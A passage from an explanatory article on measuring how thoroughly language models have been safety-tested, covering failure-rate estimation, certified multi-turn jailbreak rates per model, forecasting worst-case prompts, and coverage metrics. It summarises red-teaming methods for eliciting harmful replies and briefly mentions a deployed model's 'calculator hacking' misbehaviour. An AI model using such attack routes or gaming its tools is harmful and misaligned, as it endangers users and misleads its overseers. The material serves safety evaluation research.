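If the shop's tester has seen 100 types of failure, 40 of them once and 20 twice, about 40 more types remain unseen, and the tests have found roughly 71% of all types. The same calculation could help with maps of response descriptors, where the tester doesn't know how many of the empty cells the model can fill. The estimate tends to be too low when many types are very rare.

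Because AFL is adaptive, Böhme limits all such claims to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. The estimates were fairly accurate in his experiments, but they could not predict sudden discoveries. Ten minutes into one run, the forecast was that statement coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% within five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

The basic estimate is also too high when one test reveals several new types. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the tests that contain at least one type seen in no other test. If the shop's 40 types came from 25 conversations, the estimate falls from 4% to 2.5%. On eight real programs, this change reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value.

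To use Good–Turing on a language model, someone must decide when two failures are of the same type. The estimate equals the overall failure rate if every wrong answer counts as its own type, and drops to zero after the second wrong answer if they all count as one type. Conversation states and transitions are easier to count. In Lin and colleagues' graph of an airline agent, at least 48 of the 54 transitions probably occurred only once in about 60 steps, so about 80% of further steps would be new transitions. This figure is rough because steps in the same conversation are not independent.

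### Certified failure rates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, used random sampling to put limits on the failure rate in multi-turn conversations. They took 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each, language models wrote questions related to a harmful request, and the researchers kept 100. They then linked questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A program drew conversations at random from these questions in one of four ways:

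- It picked questions at random and sometimes added known jailbreak text.
- It followed a random path along the links.
- It followed a random path that ended close to the harmful request.
- It chose each question according to whether the model had refused the previous one.

GPT-4o judged 50 conversations for each scenario and method, which gave a 95% confidence interval for the share that drew a catastrophic response. The table gives the median interval across scenarios.

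| Model | Chemical and biological, random path | Cybercrime, random path | Cybercrime, path ending near the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2–29.1% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1–49.8% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
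| Mistral Large | 31.8–60.7% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% |

The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample. One catastrophic conversation in 50 gives an interval of 0.1% to 10.6%, and none in 50 still leaves an upper limit of 7.1%. The large number of possible conversations does not widen the intervals. A pool of 100 questions allows ten billion sequences of five, but 50 random samples would give the same interval if there were only ten sequences.

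The results also depend heavily on how the program generates conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the interval for the failure rate was 2.8% to 20.5% with randomly picked questions, well below the interval for paths ending near the request. Each interval estimates the model's failure rate only for conversations generated in that way.

*Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications, relies on independent samples from a defined distribution, and its developers knew of no other formal way to certify systems built on language models. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) instead derives a guarantee for a conversation from guarantees for its turns. Multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives a weak result for long conversations. If each turn is safe with at least 99% probability, the guarantee is 90% for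 ten turns (0.99^10) and 61% for 50. The paper therefore groups turns into modes and looks for tighter limits within each mode and on the transitions between them. Sampling whole conversations avoids the multiplication.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Prompts that have not yet failed can still help predict failures on untested prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. They used these probabilities to forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set would be to produce that output.

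Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 (1%) for the worst of 10,000 and 10^−1 (10%) for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

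They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

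The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked the trend over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six. Even when the forecast for the worst prompt is accurate, the total risk can be much higher. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

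### Rare replies to one prompt

Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. As in Broadwater and Broadwater's repeated runs, some of the increase may be false alarms by the judge.

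To reduce the number of samples, they used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the copy, and gave each reply this weight:

weight = probability in the original model / probability in the altered copy

Suppose the shop's model gives one wrong reply with probability 0.0001, and the altered copy gives it with probability 0.1. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 500 samples from the altered copy, the reply should occur about 50 times, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing the reply. In the experiments, this method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn prompts.

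Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability went from about one in seven million to one in 700. Most maps would put all versions of a request in the same cell, even though testing one would reveal little about the others.

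They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so most requests in the 70% had other versions in the 30%, which made this an easy test of how well the method predicts new prompts.

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies to a fixed prompt and add up the model's probabilities for the harmful ones they find. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, as judged by their classifier, however selective the search was. It can therefore prove that a model is unsafe to at least that degree, but it can't prove that the model is safe.

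Eshra and colleagues combine an adaptive search with a probability estimate for a whole distribution of prompts, without access to the model's weights. One of their experiments looks for extremely long replies. In a simplified example, the method works like this:

1. Draw random prompts and keep the tenth with the longest replies.
2. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting only those whose replies stay above the cutoff. The changes follow the original distribution, so the new prompts still represent that tenth.
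3. Again keep the tenth with the longest replies, and repeat step 2.
4. If 20% of the prompts now exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate such probabilities on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts were strings of word fragments that a program generated from random numbers. They warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often real users will see the behaviour.

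### Untested combinations as residual risk

In *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, Kuhn, of NIST, suggests instead measuring the share of t-way combinations that no test contains. He gives an example with four yes-or-no factors and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Each of the six pairs of factors has four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. The tests contain 19 of them, so 21% are untested. In the spacecraft tests described earlier, about 6% of the 2-way combinations were missing. In a set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, more than half were missing.

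These percentages are not probabilities of failure. An untested pair may be harmless, or no customer may ever produce it. To estimate how often customers do produce untested pairs, the shop's tester could draw a random sample of real messages and count how many contain one. If only 0.5% do, the 21% looks less worrying, at least for ordinary customers.

The table compares what a tester may conclude from each kind of result.

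| Result | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 15,000 random messages | The failure rate is below 0.02%, with 95% confidence | Future messages come from the same distribution |
| 40 failure types seen once in 1,000 random conversations | About 4% of further conversations will each show a new type | Same distribution, and a consistent way to sort failures |
| A forecast from 1,000 prompts | An estimate of the worst of 100,000, often within a factor of ten | Same distribution, and the trend continues |
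| No failures with every 4-way combination tested | No combination of four or fewer listed values causes a failure | Such a combination causes a failure every time it appears |

Only the last conclusion does not depend on how often customers send each kind of message, but language models often don't meet its condition.

### Attackers and changing users

The limit on the failure rate holds for the sampled distribution, which future users may not follow. If no kind of conversation becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. For example, a limit of 0.02% becomes 0.2% if k is 10.

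Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such changes matter in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. From these replies, they predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with its real conversations after release.

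Using conversations from the previous model's users caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. Differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as how tools behaved, mattered more. For a behaviour called calculator hacking, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts had smaller errors than that assumption on 8.

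The method tests only the next reply, so it does not capture how users would react to the new model. But simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early experiments. Rare behaviours remain hard to detect. The researchers set their detection threshold at about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes 100,000 conversations without a failure.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for whatever makes the model fail. Someone who finds a message that customers send once in a billion conversations can send it every time, which makes k a billion and the limit useless. A tester can treat a known attack method as its own distribution, as Wang and colleagues did, and calculate a failure rate for it, but that rate does not cover methods that attackers invent later.

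Adaptive searches imitate an attacker more closely, but Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can miss failures by looking in the wrong place, and can find others too rare to matter in practice. They suggest continuing to measure the highest-risk prompts after release, so that the forecasts reflect what users and attackers currently send.

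## Does higher coverage mean a better test?

Testers have to search widely to find failures before attackers do. Coverage is a good guide to that search only if sets of tests with higher coverage find more failures, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Neuron coverage in image classifiers

Neuron coverage was an early attempt to measure coverage inside a neural network. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed the measure because code coverage revealed little about these networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons.

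The measure can also reach its maximum too easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) found that two images activated every neuron in one small digit classifier. Testers can make the measure stricter by dividing each neuron's output range into many intervals and requiring tests to reach each one, but *NPC* (2022) points out that very fine measures need a huge number of inputs.

Several studies then checked whether coverage correlates with quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one standard score for how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. Most of the study's coverage measures correlated with each other, so their agreement was not evidence that they tracked robustness.

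In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified programs that alter images until a classifier mislabels them. To raise coverage, they made the programs favour images that activate more neurons. The resulting test images exposed fewer defects and looked less natural, and the classifier's wrong answers were concentrated in fewer categories.

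Earlier results had looked better partly because of how researchers made the tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures came from the search for altered images that fool the classifier, and that high coverage probably contributed little. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that in later studies, coverage rose with the number of errors when the tests included such images, but had no significant link to errors on natural images.

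Coverage may still lead testers to different defects than other methods do. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that used the network's gradients, which show how each small change to an image affects the output. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found.

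Researchers still debate this question. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed a measure based on how the outputs of whole layers are distributed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) later published a critical review of it.

### RACC and safety-related activity

An input can activate new neurons without bringing the network any closer to a mistake. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure only the internal activity of a language model that relates to harmful requests:

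1. Calibrate. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activity in its middle layers, which gives thousands of numbers per prompt.
2. Reduce. Principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which these records vary most.
3. Measure. For each new prompt, they calculate how far its activity lies along each direction, starting from the average of the calibration prompts.
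4. Count. Six measures summarise what a set of tests has reached. Three look at single directions, for example the share that at least one prompt activates strongly. The others look at combinations, such as the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that some prompt activates together.

To test the measures, they added four kinds of prompt to a set of harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average change in coverage on three open models with 7 billion parameters, for RACC's six measures and five older neuron-based measures.

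| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Attacks that had succeeded | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most when the added prompts were harmless and so useless for a safety test. RACC coverage rose little when these prompts were added, but RACC was less good at distinguishing successful attacks from other harmful prompts. On Vicuna-7B, both kinds of harmful prompt raised SorryBench coverage by 7.6%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, two of the six measures were already at 99% or more before Wei and colleagues added any prompts, so they could hardly rise further.

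Another experiment comes closer to testing whether coverage finds failures. Wei and colleagues built a pool of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed, and repeatedly picked the batch that would add the most coverage. When they had picked half the pool, their selections included 110 to 115 successful attacks on average using RACC, compared with 89 using the neuron measures. RACC can therefore help testers choose which prompts to run first, if they have access to the model's internal activity.

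The results also depend on the calibration prompts. When these came from two categories of harm and the tests came from two others, average coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that tests for a kind of harm missing from the calibration prompts will add little to coverage, however many failures they reveal.

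### Combination coverage and software faults

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared ten measures on eight ordinary software programs with 912 known faults. The researchers generated more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests, some at random and some chosen so that the tests differed from each other. For each set, they calculated the measures and the share of faults the tests detected.

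The measures fall into three groups. Some count combinations of values, for example by measuring the share of all 3-way combinations that the tests contain. Others describe how evenly the tests are spread. The third group alters the rules about which values can occur together and counts how many of the altered rules the tests violate.

Qin and colleagues conclude that plain combination coverage is the best predictor of fault detection, and that it works best for 3-way combinations. Even small sets contain nearly all pairs, while sets of up to 50 tests contain too few larger combinations to show clear differences. The table gives R² for 3-way coverage in the random sets. R² is the share of the variation in fault detection that a straight-line relationship with coverage explains. Each program has four versions, with between 40% and 100% of its factors.

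| Program | Faults | R² across versions |
|---|---|---|
| Flex | 149 simulated | 0.74–0.89 |
| Grep | 285 simulated | 0.39–0.95 |
| Gzip | 37 simulated | 0.04–0.51 |
| Make | 151 simulated | 0.25–0.49 |
| Sed (three versions) | 93 simulated | 0.70–0.89 |
| BusyBox | 9 real | 0.36–0.59 |
| Drupal | 160 real | 0.68–0.82 |
| Linux kernel | 28 real | 0.53–0.81 |

The table omits one version of Sed that had only six sets of tests. The average R² was 0.59, including a zero for that version. The best measure of even spread averaged 0.53, but it took too long to compute on the three programs with real faults.

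The number of tests could explain much of this relationship. A set of 50 tests contains more combinations than a set of two and also detects more faults, even if its tests are no better chosen. This explanation is supported by another measure, which divides the number of different combinations by the most that a set of that size could contain. This measure usually falls as tests are added and start to repeat combinations. Its average R² was 0.55, almost as high as for coverage, but the relationship could be negative because R² does not show direction. To find out whether coverage itself matters, the researchers would have to compare sets of the same size.

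For the three programs with real faults, the result also follows partly from the method. Qin and colleagues define each fault by certain combinations of values and count it as detected when a test contains one of them, so tests that contain more combinations will tend to detect more faults.

The ranking of the measures is uncertain too. A weighted average of coverage for combinations of different sizes had a slightly higher average R² than plain coverage (0.60). It ranked far lower on a second measure of correlation, but the figures reported for that measure match its R² figures for every version, apart from a missing final zero in one. This looks like a copying error, so the study gives little reason to prefer plain coverage to the weighted average.

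### The same tests on different grids

Coverage also depends on how the tester divides the space. Suppose the shop's tester sorts messages into five levels of politeness and five of length, and runs 15 tests that all land in different cells:

| | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness 1 | x | | x | | x |
| Politeness 2 | | x | | x | x |
| Politeness 3 | x | | x | | x |
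| Politeness 4 | | x | | x | |
| Politeness 5 | x | | x | x | x |

Coverage is 15/25, or 60%. If the tester merges level 1 with level 2 and level 3 with level 4 on both scales, nine cells remain, each with at least one test, so coverage rises to 100%. If the tester instead splits every level in two, there are 100 cells and coverage falls to 15%. The tests and their results are the same in all three cases.

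The choice of grid affects the search as well as the reported results. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) note that the number of cells changes the performance of all current quality-diversity algorithms. The QD score also depends on the grid, and it can be a poor guide even when the grid stays the same. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) found that the score did not predict well which search settings would solve a maze.

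Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, score an archive without a grid. Their program picks random target points in the descriptor space and looks for the stored solution that suits each target best:

value = score − θ × distance from the target

Both the score and the distance run from 0 to 1. The weight θ sets how much a mismatch matters, and the program tries several weights between 0 and 1 for every target.

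Suppose the target is a short, rude message, and the shop's archive holds two tests. Test A is 0.1 away and scored 0.5 for wrongness. Test B is 0.6 away and scored 0.9. With θ = 0, distance doesn't matter, so B is better, with a value of 0.9. With θ = 0.5, B is still better, with a value of 0.6 compared with 0.45 for A. With θ = 1, A is better, with a value of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for B. The average of the best values is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63. The program repeats this for many targets, so an archive gets a high score only if it has good tests near most of the space.

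This allows comparisons between archives with different numbers of cells. On a mathematical benchmark with two descriptors, MAP-Elites scored 0.79 after 90,000 evaluations, and the surrogate-based BOP-Elites scored the same after 700. In a variant, a solution counts only if it lies within a set distance of the target. A tester could adapt this variant to measure coverage as the share of random targets that have at least one test within that distance.

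The tester still has to choose the descriptors, the distance measure and the distribution of targets. The variant's distance limit plays much the same role as cell size, but reporting coverage at several limits would at least show how much the result depends on it.

### Errors in placing and judging tests

A language model's ratings often determine which cell a test belongs to, and those ratings vary. Suppose the ratings of a message's politeness have a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five ranges, each 0.2 wide, about 8% of messages land in the wrong range. With 25 ranges, as on the map by Munshi and colleagues, each is 0.04 wide and about 39% of messages land in the wrong one. Two neighbouring cells on such a map may therefore differ only because of noise in the ratings.

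More descriptors make this worse, because a test is in the right cell only if every rating is right. If each descriptor has five ranges and errors are independent, 15% of tests land in the wrong cell with two descriptors and 57% with ten.

Labeling errors matter most in rare cells. If 10 of 10,000 messages are furious and the rater wrongly labels 1% of the others as furious, about 100 of the 110 messages with that label are mistakes. The cell counts as covered, even though most of its tests belong in other cells.

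A program that rewrites messages to fit a chosen cell can also produce messages that don't fit it. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, made 1,836 variations of 97 harmful requests and had people check 150 of the variations. Of those, 137 (91%) stayed in the same category of harm. If a program had to match ten descriptors and got each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in only about 40% of messages.

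Mistakes about failures were far more common. Moshood and colleagues sent the variations to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and three judge models voted on the responses. The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with a variation. Three human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6%). In 159 cases, the variation no longer had the harmful intent of the original. In another 94, the reviewers decided the model had not complied. The rest were unclear, or the reviewers could not agree.

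Checking a random sample of variations would not have revealed the scale of this problem, because 89% of the 150 sampled had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged cases. A search for failures selects whatever the judge flags, including harmless requests that the model was right to answer. Repeating the tests would not have removed the mistakes either, because the judges classed about 80% of the repeated responses as compliant again.

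A map can magnify such errors, because one false alarm is enough to mark a cell as failing. The 293 unconfirmed cases are about 8.6% of the 3,417 tests in which the model had refused the original. If the judge made false alarms at that rate, a cell with 24 independent tests would have an 88% chance of at least one. People should therefore check the stored failure in each cell before the tester reports it. Some doubt would remain even then, because the human reviewers agreed only moderately (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers also did not check the responses that the judges had passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

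### When coverage becomes a target

A coverage measure that describes tests well can still be a poor target for improving them. When Harel-Canada and colleagues rewarded neuron coverage, the tests got worse. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used coverage to select prompts from a pool in which half were harmless or paraphrased others. When the neuron measures had selected half of the SorryBench pool, only 25% of the selected prompts were useful, compared with about 50% expected from random selection. The measures selected harmless prompts because these activated new neurons. With RACC's combined measures, 66% to 75% of the selected prompts were useful.

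The shop's tester could raise coverage without learning more by merging cells, dropping a descriptor that is hard to vary, or running one weak test in every empty cell. A search program can also raise coverage misleadingly, without anyone intending it. MAP-Elites keeps any message that lands in an empty cell, so it collects messages that the rater has put in the wrong cell.

A tester can guard against this by fixing the grid before the search starts and having a second rater check which cells a sample of the tests belongs in. It also helps to report how many confirmed failures the search found and how many the same number of random tests found. If the search reached twice as many cells as the random tests but found no more kinds of failure, the extra coverage was of little use.

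### Dimensions from requirements or from data

None of these precautions helps if the descriptors are unrelated to what the model is supposed to do. Moshood and colleagues start from the developers' own statements. They searched the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found 56 safety claims about self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. They judged that a tester could check 29 of these (52%) by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat.

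They then looked for benchmark prompts that would test each of the 29 claims. A prompt was suitable only if the model's response would count as evidence about the claim, so sharing a topic was not enough. The 97 prompts they had chosen from SORRY-Bench included a suitable prompt for only 17 claims, leaving 12 without one. A map organised by topic would have shown no gap, because the benchmark included prompts on all three topics.

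Compliance with a harmful request would be evidence against 11 of the 29 claims. Nine of those 11 had suitable prompts, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine. Both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests, so a test without variations would have looked reassuring.

If testers choose dimensions this way, an empty cell means the developer has made a claim that nobody has tested. Testers also can't as easily raise the coverage figure by redrawing the grid. The shop's tester could take factors from the returns policy, such as days since purchase, proof of purchase and whether the customer has worn the shoes.

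But linking claims to tests takes judgement. One claim in the study is that Claude Opus 4.8 declines some questions it could answer, and that this does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The claim describes results on a benchmark of questions about bias. Moshood and colleagues count a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample, although Anthropic might reply that the claim was only about the benchmark. When the three researchers judged whether compliance would contradict a claim, their agreement was only 0.46 on the same scale.

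Stated requirements also leave out whatever the developer did not think of or chose not to mention. All 25 claims from the GPT-5.5 system card concerned harmful and violent content, so a map based on them would have no cells for self-harm or bias. The returns policy has no rule about tone, yet the shop's model may give in to angry customers.

This is a reason to find dimensions in data. Learned descriptors, or cells taken from a dataset as in *Discount Model Search*, may capture properties that nobody listed. But data have gaps too. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that tests with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training data. RACC has a similar weakness because it depends on its calibration prompts.

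The shop's tester can combine the two approaches by starting with the policy and adding a descriptor for any other property that affects the failure rate. Suppose that in 1,000 random conversations, the model fails in 16 of the 200 that mention a gift (8%) and in 8 of the other 800 (1%). The tester should check the difference in a fresh sample, because comparing dozens of properties will turn up a few differences by chance. If the difference appears again, the tester should add a descriptor for gifts, even though the returns policy has no rule about them.
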